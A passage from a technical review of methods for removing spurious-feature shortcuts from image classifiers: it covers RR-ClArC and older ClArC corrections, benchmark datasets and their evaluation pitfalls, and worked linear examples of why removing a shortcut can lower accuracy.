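The advantage was smaller on other networks. On EfficientNet-B0, the logistic, SVM and pattern CAVs all reached a shifted accuracy of 75% on the X-rays. On a vision transformer, logistic regression scored 62% and the pattern CAV 61%. For band-aids, which occur naturally in the lesion photographs, the choice of CAV made little difference on any of the four main networks. In a preprint of the same paper, Pahde and colleagues also report that the pattern CAV did worse than logistic regression on the X-rays with ResNet-18, where shifted accuracy was 67% against 74%. They suggest that other useful signals may have been correlated with the brightness direction.

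### The penalty

Dreyer and colleagues call their penalty Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation, or RR-ClArC. It follows from asking how the output changes when the activations move a small distance ε along the CAV h. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, the output changes by approximately ε(g·h). Dividing by ε gives the rate of change, g·h. The output is locally insensitive to the confounder when this rate is zero, so the penalty squares it:

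loss = task loss + λ (g·h)²

Squaring g·h penalizes positive and negative effects equally. For example, if h is (0.6, 0.8) and g is (2, 1), g·h is 2 and the penalty is 4. If g is (4, −3), g·h is zero and so is the penalty, even though this gradient is larger. The network can therefore stay very sensitive to other features in the same neurons. A penalty that squared each neuron's gradient separately would give 5 in the first case and 25 in the second, so it would penalize the network more when it is not sensitive to the concept.

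Doubling the length of h quadruples the penalty, so the right λ depends on how the program scales the CAV as well as on the size of the gradients. Dreyer and colleagues searched values of λ from 50 to 10¹². For the X-rays, the best value was 10⁸ on VGG-16 and 5 × 10¹¹ on EfficientNet-B0.

### Choosing which classes to correct

A classifier outputs one score for each class, so the program has to combine the scores before it can compute a single gradient. RR-ClArC uses a weighted sum, with the weights in a vector m.

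Setting every weight to 1 can hide the confounder's effect. If a timestamp raises one class's score at a rate of 2 and lowers another's at the same rate, the sum of the scores doesn't change and the penalty is zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore set each weight randomly to 1 or −1 for each image. The two effects then cancel half the time and otherwise add up to 4 or −4, which gives a penalty of 16, so the average penalty is 8, or 2² + 2². In general, the average penalty equals the sum of the squared sensitivities of all the classes, because the random signs make the products of different classes' sensitivities average out to zero.

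Random signs were only slightly better than setting every weight to 1. Using the sum of log-probabilities instead of the class scores greatly increased clean accuracy on the X-rays but did not remove the timestamp shortcut in ImageNet.

To correct a single class, the program sets that class's weight to 1 and all the others to 0.

### Why the earlier layers stay frozen

RR-ClArC starts from a trained network and fine-tunes only the head. The CAV is a direction in the activations of one layer, and if the layers before it changed during fine-tuning, the confounder could move to a different direction. The penalty on the old direction could then be zero while the network still used the confounder.

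Freezing the earlier layers also limits fine-tuning, because the head can give more weight to useful features those layers already extract but can't make them extract new ones. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a further round of fine-tuning on clean data could unfreeze these layers.

The choice of layer is still an open question. Networks tend to represent colours and edges in early layers and more abstract concepts in later ones. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* that CAVs for the same concept can be inconsistent across layers and depend on where in the image the concept appears. Pahde and colleagues report in a preprint that corrections on VGG-16 were better in layers closer to the output.

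### What the penalty can miss

The penalty acts on only one direction, so its effectiveness depends on how accurately the concept activation vector (CAV) matches the confounder's direction. In the two-neuron example, a classifier CAV of (1, −0.83) gives a penalty of zero when the output's gradient is (0.83, 1), even though the output still rises by 0.83 for every unit of the confounder.

Like the input-gradient penalty, RR-ClArC measures only the effect of small changes around the training examples. If the head is a single linear layer, its gradient is the same everywhere, so a zero penalty rules out any effect along h. VGG-16 has several layers after its last convolution, with ReLU activations between them, so its output could have zero gradient along h at the training activations and still change farther along h.

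A penalty on the "tench" score alone would also miss a timestamp's effect on the scores of other classes. The probability of a class depends on its score relative to the others, so the timestamp could still make "tench" more likely by lowering the other scores.

### Removing or adding the confounder

RR-ClArC extends an older framework, Class Artifact Compensation, from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). The two older methods also use a CAV, but they change the activations directly:

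a′ = a + (c − a·h)h

Here h is the confounder direction, scaled to length 1, and a·h is the amount of that direction in the activations a. The formula sets this amount to a fixed level c and leaves the part of a at right angles to h unchanged.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) applies the formula when the network is in use. It sets c to the average level along the confounder direction h in images without the confounder. If h is (0, 1) and that average is 1, activations of (3, 5) become (3, 1). The method usually needs no further training. However, it changes the activations for every image, including clean ones, and removes any useful information that lies along h. It can also raise the level along h in images that start below the average.

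Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) instead sets c during fine-tuning to the average level in images that contain the confounder, so every training example appears to have it and it no longer helps to predict the label. Fine-tuning is necessary because the uncorrected network would tend to assign all of these examples to the confounder's class.

A-ClArC can leave some of the shortcut in place, because its loss does not penalise sensitivity to h. Suppose a linear head has a weight of 2 along h and a bias of 0, clean images have a level of 0, and A-ClArC sets every image to 1. This adds 2 to every score. Gradient descent cancels the increase by lowering the weight and the bias equally, to 1 and −1. The training scores are now correct, but the output keeps half of its original sensitivity to the confounder.

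*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* tested A-ClArC at different layers of VGG-16, using 100 ImageNet classes. One confounder was a pattern laid over photographs in the class "jigsaw puzzle". The correction worked best at the input layer, probably because a simple change to the pixels could reproduce the pattern. The pattern is hard to call spurious, though, because in many of the photographs it was the only sign of a jigsaw puzzle.

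### The timestamp experiment

Dreyer and colleagues tested class-specific correction by adding a timestamp to half of the ImageNet training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish. To strengthen the shortcut, they also put timestamps on 0.1% of images from all classes and relabelled those images as tench. The corrected network's "tench" score should not depend on the timestamp, but its "digital clock" score may legitimately depend on similar features, such as printed numbers.

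For each network, the researchers chose the 20 classes whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp to images. For VGG-16, these included "digital clock", "scoreboard", "menu" and "web site", and less obvious ones such as "bathing cap" and "nematode". They then measured how each correction changed accuracy on clean images of these classes.

In VGG-16, P-ClArC and A-ClArC significantly reduced accuracy on the related classes. RR-ClArC preserved that accuracy when it penalised only the "tench" score, and so did the input-gradient penalty. When RR-ClArC penalised every class, it had much the same effect as P-ClArC and A-ClArC. RR-ClArC's advantage therefore came from penalising a chosen class, which neither of those older methods allows.

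This kind of damage would barely change the average accuracy over all classes. Twenty classes are 2% of ImageNet's 1,000, so a 10-point drop in each would lower overall accuracy by 0.2 points. P-ClArC lowered VGG-16's overall clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

The effect varied by network. On ResNet-18, P-ClArC raised accuracy on the related classes. Dreyer and colleagues explain that P-ClArC had added the timestamp direction to images that had less of it than average, which helped the network recognise classes that use similar features.

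### Computing costs

RR-ClArC needs an extra backward pass to calculate its gradient, but only from the output to the layer with the CAV, whereas the input-gradient penalty's pass must continue back to the pixels. The table shows how much each penalty added to training time per epoch (one pass through the training data), averaged over four datasets.

| Network | RR-ClArC | Input-gradient penalty |
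|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20% | 73% |
| ResNet-18 | 8% | 24% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 15% | 756% |

Individual results varied widely around these averages. On VGG-16, RR-ClArC added 2% to fine-tuning time on the X-rays but 67% on CelebA. The very high figure for the input-gradient penalty on EfficientNet-B0 came mainly from the weight-update step, where differentiating the penalty required far more computation. A-ClArC took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

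The CAV adds little computation. A pattern CAV requires one pass through the labelled images and a subtraction, with no settings to tune. For the classifier CAVs, Dreyer and colleagues had to search over 11 regularisation strengths.

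## What do the benchmarks measure, and what do they leave out?

Researchers test explanation penalties on datasets with a known confounder. What the results mean depends on whether the confounder has a definite location, whether the experimenters inserted it, whether there are test images without it, and how many images the smallest test group has.

| Dataset | Confounder | Location | Origin | Test images without it | Smallest test group |
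|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | Grey square | Corner | Inserted | No | About 1,000 per digit |
| Waterbirds | Land or water background | Around the bird | Inserted | No | 642 |
| Spawrious | Background | Around the dog | Inserted | No | Depends on the version |
| CelebA hair colour | Gender | Face and hair | Natural | No | 165 in one version |
| CelebA hair colour | Shirt collar | Varies | Natural | Yes | Depends on the split |
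| Skin lesions (ISIC) | Timestamp or hidden message | Small area or whole image | Inserted | Yes | Smallest class |
| Bone Age X-rays | Brightness | Whole image | Inserted | Yes | Smallest class |
| ImageNet | Timestamp | Small area | Inserted | Yes | Smallest class |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital colour | Whole image | Natural, strengthened by sampling | No | 1,700 |
| Follicles | Follicle size | The follicle itself | Natural | No | At most 24 |
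| cFMNIST | Patch, background or colour cast | Corner, surroundings or whole image | Inserted | Yes | About 50 per pairing of class and cue |

### Where the confounder is

Decoy MNIST is the easiest case for a mask, which can cover the grey square without touching the digit. It is also an extreme case because the shortcut matches the label in every training example, so only the penalty or general regularisation can push the model to ignore it.

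Dembinsky and colleagues built cFMNIST in 2026 to compare kinds of confounder on the same task. Each image shows an item of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST collection, pasted at a random position onto a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In one version, the confounder is a coloured square in the upper-left corner. In the others, it is the type of background photograph or a colour cast over the whole image.

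The confounder matches the clothing class with a probability of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. A network that used only the confounder would score 50%, 80% or 95% in distribution, but only 10% on a test set that assigns the ten cues at random. About 10,000, 4,000 or 1,000 of the 20,000 training images contradict the shortcut. At higher correlations, a network loses more predictive information by ignoring the confounder, but the clothing is no harder to recognise.

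Dembinsky and colleagues also test each network on the clothing alone and on the confounder alone. They subtract the confounder accuracy from the clothing accuracy to show which source the network can use better.

In Waterbirds, the confounder is the background around the bird. *Just Train Twice*, a 2021 paper on a rival debiasing method, reports that the dataset labels seabirds and waterfowl as "waterbirds" and all other species as "landbirds", and that each bird was cut out of its photograph and pasted onto an ocean, lake or forest scene. In training, 95% of each class has the matching background. The validation and test sets split each class evenly between land and water backgrounds.

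Spawrious consists of synthetic images of four dog breeds against different backgrounds. In its one-to-one version, each breed has its own background during training. In the many-to-many version, a group of breeds shares a group of backgrounds, and the pairings change in the test data. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) report in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* that ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.1% on the easy one-to-one version and 54.9% on the hard many-to-many version.

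### Inserted and natural confounders

An experimenter who inserts a confounder can compare two copies of an image that differ only in that confounder. Dreyer and colleagues used such pairs to check their CAVs. Waterbirds allows a similar comparison because a program can change the background without changing the bird. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), which presents another debiasing method, reports that swapping the background changed 13.1% of predictions before its correction and 1.5% after.

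An image without the inserted artefact may still contain natural ones. For example, skin-lesion photographs without inserted timestamps can include coloured patches. Inserted artefacts also tend to be simpler than natural ones, which makes them easier to mask or to represent with a single direction.

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. In the hair-colour task, the usual training set has 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men, so gender predicts hair colour. But no single mark in the image shows gender, so a network has to combine features such as beards, make-up and hairstyle. A shirt collar is a more compact natural confounder for the same task.

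Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. Delzer and Bender used images from two hospitals, one set tinted pink and the other purple. The tints were already in the images, but the researchers selected the images so that the hospital matched the diagnosis 98% of the time. *CIV-DG* (2026) builds a different test from the same collection by adding an artificial variable that varies with the hospital, so the two papers' results on "Camelyon17" are not comparable. Delzer and Bender also report that the collection covers four hospitals, while *CIV-DG* reports five.

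The Follicles dataset has 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, which a network must classify as primordial or growing. The network should use the number of cell layers, but size also correlates with the class, since 83% of the primordial follicles are small and 80% of the growing ones are large. A mask cannot separate size from the follicle itself. This correlation is natural and weaker than those in most of the artificial datasets.

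Simple confounders cause more severe failures. Delzer and Bender trained uncorrected networks on two CelebA tasks with the same 98% link between confounder and label. Average group accuracy was 51.3%, close to guessing, when the confounder was a watermark's opacity, and 72.7% when it was gender. The tasks also differed (smiling and hair colour), but the result suggests that a correction has more room to improve accuracy on an inserted watermark than on a complex natural confounder.

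### An artefact on every image or balanced groups?

Some test sets have the artefact on every image, while others contain equal numbers of images with and without it. If there are two equally large classes, clean accuracy is the average of the two classes' accuracies on images without the artefact, and accuracy on the fully marked set is the same average on images with it. Average group accuracy is the mean of these two figures.

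Average group accuracy can hide how much a network relies on the artefact. A network that scores 90% on clean images and 50% on marked ones averages 70%, and so does one that scores 70% on both. The first is good at the task but still relies on the artefact, while the second is less affected by the artefact but worse at the task. Researchers who raise λ need the accuracy on each group to tell these outcomes apart.

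A fully marked test set isn't enough alone either. Every image contains the same artefact, so a network can adjust to it. For example, A-ClArC fine-tunes on activations that all contain the confounder, and could do well on marked images while making mistakes on clean ones. Averaging over classes can also hide errors in one direction. If the artefact pushes predictions towards class B, a network might classify 100% of the marked images in class B correctly but only 40% of those in class A. With classes of equal size, accuracy on the fully marked set is then 70%, but worst-group accuracy is at most 40%.

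Gender, hospital colour and follicle size have no "absent" state, so clean accuracy is undefined for them. Balanced groups are the practical alternative.

### What should "preserved" accuracy mean?

The right ceiling for the corrected network's accuracy is the accuracy of the same type of network trained on an equally large dataset in which the confounder does not predict the label. This measures how well the useful features work without the shortcut. The uncorrected network's in-distribution accuracy is too high a standard, because part of it comes from the shortcut. Its accuracy on data without the shortcut may be too low, because a network that relied on the shortcut may have learned the real task poorly.

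For example, suppose the uncorrected network scores 98% in distribution and 80% on clean images, and the corrected one scores 86% on clean images. The correction appears to lower accuracy by 12 points if 86% is compared with the uncorrected network's in-distribution score, and to raise it by 6 points if 86% is compared with that network's score on clean images. If a network trained on unconfounded data scores 90% on the same clean images, the corrected network is 4 points below the accuracy achievable on the task.

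Ross and colleagues made this comparison in 2017 when they trained the same network on ordinary MNIST. cFMNIST includes a version with no shortcut, which allows the same comparison. Delzer and Bender also trained networks on balanced data, but used them as stand-ins for a human expert who judges altered images.

A reference network trained without any colour casts may do badly on tinted images simply because they are unfamiliar. For shifted accuracy, a fairer reference would be a network trained on images with randomly assigned tints. Dembinsky and colleagues use random assignment only for testing.

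A suitable reference is harder to make from natural data. Balancing the four CelebA groups would leave 1,387 images in each, or 5,548 in total, which is 3.4% of the usual training set. The reference network could then do worse because it had fewer examples. For a fair comparison, the penalised network would have to train on a sample of the same size.

### Small groups and wrong labels

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that the smallest Waterbirds group, waterbirds on land, has 56 training images and 642 test images. At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points on those 642 test images and about 8 points on the 165 images in Delzer and Bender's smallest CelebA test group. Training more networks does not reduce these margins, because every run uses the same test images.

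In Follicles, the training set contains 93 of the 117 small growing follicles, which leaves 24 for the validation and test sets together. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several noisy measurements, so small groups bias it downwards. If a network's true accuracy were 80% in each of four groups and each group had 12 test images, the lowest measured accuracy would average only 68%.

Delzer and Bender argue that earlier evaluations made tuning unrealistically easy by validating on plenty of images from the small groups. To imitate medical projects with little data, they used validation sets of 200 images, with two in each small group. On Camelyon17, an uncorrected network had an average group accuracy of 75.0% on the validation set but 55.3% on the balanced test set.

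Spawrious has no official validation set, so researchers make their own. *Peel, Don't Whack* holds out 20% of the training distribution, where the shortcut still works. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) takes 10% of the images in each test group, so its validation data include images where the shortcut fails. Results can also differ widely between versions of the same benchmark. On Waterbirds, ordinary training has a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% in *Peel, Don't Whack* but 23.7% in the experiments of Medina and colleagues, who changed the group proportions.

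Some of CelebA's labels are also wrong. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label CelebA's 40 attributes. The two labelers agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of them. Among 5,068 duplicate appearances of faces, the existing labels contradicted each other in 10 to 860 cases, depending on the attribute. The researchers also estimated that up to 40% of the labels indicating a beard were wrong.

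These figures do not include an error rate for hair colour, but even a low rate could matter in a small group. If annotators had marked just 1% of the non-blond men in the training set as blond, nearly half of the 1,387 "blond men" would have the wrong label. If the test set had errors at the same rate, a perfect classifier would score only slightly above 50% on that group.

### When the confounder is real evidence

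Chest X-rays of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, often show a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) cites this as a dangerous shortcut, since a network that relies on the drain could miss the condition in untreated patients.

The widely used CXR-14 collection has no known images of healthy patients with drains, which leaves only three of the usual four groups: healthy patients without a drain, sick patients with one, and sick patients without one. Treating a drain as a sign of illness therefore causes no errors on this data, but treating its absence as a sign of health can lead a model to miss illness in patients without drains.

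A penalty that made the network ignore drains could lower overall accuracy without helping untreated patients. The more useful measure is how well the network separates healthy from sick patients among those without drains. The validation set contains 204 sick patients without drains and 300 with them.

### Do the benchmarks test the right thing?

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. They then proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark:

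- Ordinary training should give clearly different accuracies in different groups.
- Different correction methods should have different worst-group accuracies.
- Benchmarks on which the shortcut causes similar difficulty should rank the methods similarly.

To measure that difficulty, they trained one network normally and another with extra weight on small groups:

K = log [P(correct labels in the worst group | reweighted network) / P(correct labels in the worst group | ordinary network)]

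A high K means that the shortcut accounts for much of the task's difficulty. The table gives some of the results. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The agreement score measures how strongly rankings diverge as K does, so a higher score is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
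| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (text) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG failed all three tests. Waterbirds tied for the highest agreement score, but this may partly reflect the inclusion of Citybirds, a near copy with the same K but urban and rural backgrounds. Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA on ethical grounds, because its gender label is binary and assigned by outsiders, and argue that nobody should use it as a benchmark.

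They recommend choosing a method by its results on the valid benchmark with the closest K. In their trials, this beat choosing by average results on four of eight datasets and tied on one, but the largest gain over the better average was only 1.1 points. The rankings also provide little evidence about explanation penalties. Delzer and Bender note that standard benchmark suites, including the one used in this analysis, do not yet cover RR-ClArC.

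Tests that use data from a new source, such as a different hospital, may also fail to reveal reliance on spurious features. On many of them, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher accuracy on the new data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a change in the data reveals this reliance, and show that the pattern disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the pattern. A penalty could look unnecessary on such a dataset merely because the shortcut still predicts the label there.

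An average can also hide failures within the new data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched for subsets of test images on which the usual pattern breaks down. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (MIT EECS) reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. Because the method looks for subsets where models fail, the 75% figure does not estimate how often a typical group of patients would be affected.

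Most of the datasets in the first table also break the link for only one confounder at a time. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023) criticised Waterbirds for this, since real images can contain several shortcuts and a network might switch from one to another. UrbanCars tests for this switching by making both the background and a second object confounders. *Peel, Don't Whack* uses UrbanCars to measure a network's sensitivity to each confounder separately.

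## Why can removing a spurious feature lower accuracy?

A network can lose accuracy for several reasons when a penalty stops it from using a spurious feature. The feature may also predict the label in the test data, as in the watermark example. The penalty may suppress useful features too. When training data are scarce, removing a feature can also change the model's predictions on inputs unlike those it was trained on. And some features that researchers call spurious are partly needed for the task.

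### A linear example

Suppose the label y has a variance of 1. The useful feature x is y plus noise with a variance of 1, and the shortcut s is y plus noise with a variance of 0.25, so the shortcut is the clearer signal in training. The model predicts y as w_x·x + w_s·s, and training minimises:

loss = mean squared error + λ·w_s²

The output's gradient with respect to s is simply w_s, so this is an input-gradient penalty on the shortcut. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives:

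w_s = 1/(1.5 + 2λ) and w_x = (1 − w_s)/2

The table shows the mean squared error under three test conditions. In the shifted data, s has the same variance as before but is independent of y. In the clean data, s is always 0.

| λ | w_x | w_s | In-distribution error | Shifted error | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1.278 | 0.722 |
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.286 | 0.276 | 0.643 | 0.541 |
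| 10 | 0.477 | 0.047 | 0.455 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
| Infinity | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

As λ rises, the in-distribution error triples while the shifted error falls by more than half. Without the penalty, the model's error on the shifted data is above 1, which is the error of a model that always predicts 0. The penalty also triples the weight of the useful feature. The final error of 0.500 is the lowest any linear model can reach with x alone.

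Raising λ from 0 to 1 achieves 82% of the possible reduction in shifted error and causes 33% of the total increase in in-distribution error. Above 1, the same reduction in shifted error brings a larger increase in in-distribution error, but shifted error never rises.

These are the errors with unlimited training data, so collecting more of the same data would not recover the in-distribution accuracy lost by removing the shortcut. The shortcut helps to predict y in that data because x is noisy.

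### Test data that reward the shortcut

A similar pattern appears in models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) studied two algorithms that use only the order of the values they sample. Stretching the scale of those values unevenly doesn't affect how the algorithms perform, but it changes many of the numerical features that describe the problem to the model.

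A model trained on all 59 features had an R² (the share of the variation that its predictions explain) of 0.85 on ordinary test problems and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model trained only on the features that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both. Dropping the other features seems to lower R² by 0.40 on the ordinary test, but it raises R² by 0.22 on the stretched problems.

Some of that drop was avoidable. When Tanaka and colleagues computed the features from the ranks of the values, which stretching can't change, R² was 0.66 on both tests. So about half of the 0.40 drop came from discarding useful information along with the shortcut.

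Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, measured the same trade-off in text classification using invariant risk minimisation. This method uses two training sets in which the shortcut's correlation with the label differs in strength, and penalises the model if rescaling its outputs would lower the loss on either set. The penalty favours features whose link to the label is the same in both sets. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, it lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, but raised accuracy by 6.9 to 58.1 points on test data that reversed the shortcut. The gains would probably be smaller on a test set that assigned the shortcut at random.

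A model that uses a shortcut can score higher on an in-distribution test even when the shortcut adds no information. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025), half of the inputs are core features and half are spurious, and the label depends only on the core features plus noise. The model is a linear regression with a ridge penalty, the sum of the squared weights times a strength coefficient. Unlike an explanation penalty, the ridge penalty applies equally to core and spurious features.

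To measure reliance on the spurious features, Bombari and Mondelli replace an example's core features with those of an unrelated example. They then calculate the covariance C between the model's output and the original label. Any positive covariance must come from the spurious features.

With no ridge penalty and more examples than inputs, C is zero on average, but adding the penalty can make it rise. For example, suppose y equals x exactly, and the shortcut s has a correlation of 0.8 with x, with both features having a variance of 1. Ordinary regression gives x a weight of 1 and s a weight of 0. At a ridge strength of 0.6, the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, because splitting the weight between two correlated features reduces the sum of squared weights, which ridge penalizes. At a strength of 10, both weights are below 0.1, so the shortcut's weight first rises and then falls as the penalty grows.

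The main trade-off theorem assumes that the core features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that there are enough examples for each input. Under these conditions, the ridge strength that minimizes in-distribution loss lies in the range where C is positive and still rising. Tuning the ridge penalty on an ordinary validation set therefore selects a model that relies partly on the spurious features.

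When the core and spurious features become independent, that reliance puts a lower bound on the model's error. If the outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), or 0.4 when C is 0.6.

Turning off the ridge penalty does not stop large networks from learning spurious correlations. Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer networks on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and the networks learned spurious correlations even with almost no regularisation. They also prove that the predictions of a very wide network with a fixed, random first layer approach those of a linear regression with a ridge penalty, even when the network itself has none.

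### Penalties that also reach useful features

In the first linear example, the penalty acts on exactly the right weight. A concept activation vector (CAV) may be less accurate. Suppose the penalised direction is h = (1, 2)/√5, in the order (x, s), when it should be (0, 1). It is off by about 27 degrees, which is less than the error that Dreyer and colleagues measured for classifier CAVs on VGG-16. The penalty is now λ(h·w)², and the weights are:

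w_x = (0.25 + 0.4λ)/(1.5 + 1.05λ) and w_s = (1 − 0.2λ)/(1.5 + 1.05λ)

| λ | w_x | w_s | In-distribution error | Shifted error | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1.278 | 0.722 |
| 1 | 0.255 | 0.314 | 0.276 | 0.743 | 0.620 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| 8 | 0.348 | −0.061 | 0.629 | 0.551 | 0.546 |
| Infinity | 0.381 | −0.190 | 0.810 | 0.574 | 0.528 |

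The model stops using the shortcut at λ = 5, but the penalty is still above zero because h also includes some of the useful feature x. The penalty is zero only when w_s = −w_x/2, so to keep using x without a penalty, the model has to give the shortcut a negative weight.

The shifted error is lowest near λ = 8 and then rises, so misalignment alone can produce a turning point like the one researchers have observed in deep networks. The clean error keeps falling because a negative weight on s does no harm when s is 0, so someone who measured only clean accuracy would not notice the problem.

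Computing the direction from both classes together can tilt it. In this example, the covariance of (x, s) with the shortcut is (1, 1.25), which points 39 degrees away from s. Holding y fixed, for example by using images from only one class, gives a covariance of (0, 0.25), which points exactly along s.

An infinitely large λ has the same effect as deleting the direction h from the features and refitting the model. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if a linear classifier is refitted without regularisation after such a deletion, its predictions depend only on which directions were removed. Rearranging the remaining features therefore can't make up for a badly chosen direction.

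Even a well-chosen direction for a spurious concept can overlap with the direction that is useful for the task, so removing it can lower accuracy. Holstege and colleagues explain that this overlap tends to grow as the concept becomes more strongly correlated with the label. They tested this on language models, trying to remove gender stereotypes about professions such as "nurse" while keeping the factual gender of words such as "waitress".

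In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in a word's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 4.0, and a one-unit rise in its factual score multiplied them by 19.0. LEACE, a standard removal method, cut these multipliers to 0.9 and 7.7. A method that also preserves the features' covariance with the factual score cut them to 0.8 and 13.4. The output layer was not refitted, so the way each method treated the remaining directions affected the results.

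### Penalties without a clear target

Debiasing is more likely to damage useful features when nobody knows which features are spurious. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies linear models with two sets of features. One set contains features that experts know affect the label. The other comes from a pretrained network and mixes useful features with shortcuts, so the simplest penalties shrink the weights on all the features in that set.

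In one of their synthetic datasets, C₁ and C₂ are known features, U₁ and U₂ are useful features in the mixed set, and S is the shortcut:

y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂

S = −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂

So y = 4C₁ + S in the training data. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, is 3 if the model uses U₁ and U₂ but only 1 if it uses S. The penalty therefore favours the shortcut S, and in the experiment L1 put all the weight on it.

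An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights, so it favours spreading weight across features. With a very weak L2 penalty, the best solution gives the shortcut S a weight of 0.83 and the useful features U₁ and U₂ weights of 0.17 and 0.33. The penalty therefore suppresses the useful features while strengthening the shortcut.

Hong and colleagues also derive conditions under which each penalty removes a shortcut. Suppose the shortcut is S = aC + bU, where a and b are positive, C and U both raise the label, and the L1 penalty covers all three weights. One unit of weight on S then replaces a + b units on C and U, so L1 favours removing the shortcut only if a + b is less than 1. They recommend standardising the features to help meet this condition, but standardising can instead make it fail. If C and U are uncorrelated and every feature has a variance of 1, then a² + b² = 1, so a + b is greater than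 1.

Their claim that L2 never increases a shortcut's weight is also too strong. The proof shows that L2 shrinks certain combinations of weights, but a single weight can still grow. In the ridge example above, the shortcut's weight rises from 0 to 0.25.

Another experiment varied the correlation between the shortcut and a useful feature in the mixed set. The table gives the mean squared error on test data where the shortcut is random.

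| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.756 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.197 | 0.000 |
| 0.15 | 0.550 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 1.575 | 0.000 |
| 0.41 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1.480 | 5.891 | 0.000 |

EYE (Expert Yielded Estimates) combines L1 and L2 terms and encourages the model to use the known features. At the highest correlation, both EYE and L2 did much worse than no penalty. Training error was close to zero for every method, so it did not reflect this difference.

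Causal effect regularisation penalises features more heavily when their estimated effect on the label is smaller. It worked in all of these synthetic tests, but the experimenters had supplied a near-zero estimate of the shortcut's effect. A mask gives an explanation penalty the same kind of information. The results therefore support penalising a known shortcut, but not shrinking a whole set of features in the hope that the shortcut will disappear first.

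The right strength also depended on the data. On coloured digits, raising the strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC by nearly 0.9, where AUC measures how well a model separates two classes on a scale from 0 to 1. On a text task in which negation was the shortcut, strengths above 0.01 reduced the model's reliance on negation but also made its predictions worse.

### How limited data can make removal harmful

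Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even if the useful features stay intact and determine the label exactly. They study linear models with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights fit such data perfectly, and they assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

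In one example, the label is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and the shortcut is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training point is z = (1, 0, 0), so y is 2 and s is 1. Because z₂ and z₃ are both 0, this point gives no information about how they affect y.

Without the shortcut s, the smallest weights that fit the data are (2, 0, 0), with a sum of squares of 4. With s, the model can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum to 2. Because s depends on the three useful features, the model's effective weights on them are (2, 2, −2). The weight on z₂ happens to be correct, but the weight on z₃ is wrong.

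Whether removing s helps depends on the test group. For z = (0, 1, 0), removal raises the squared error from 0 to 4. For z = (0, 0, 1), removal lowers it from 16 to 4. (Khani and Liang's commentary on this example swaps the two groups, but their weights give these errors.)

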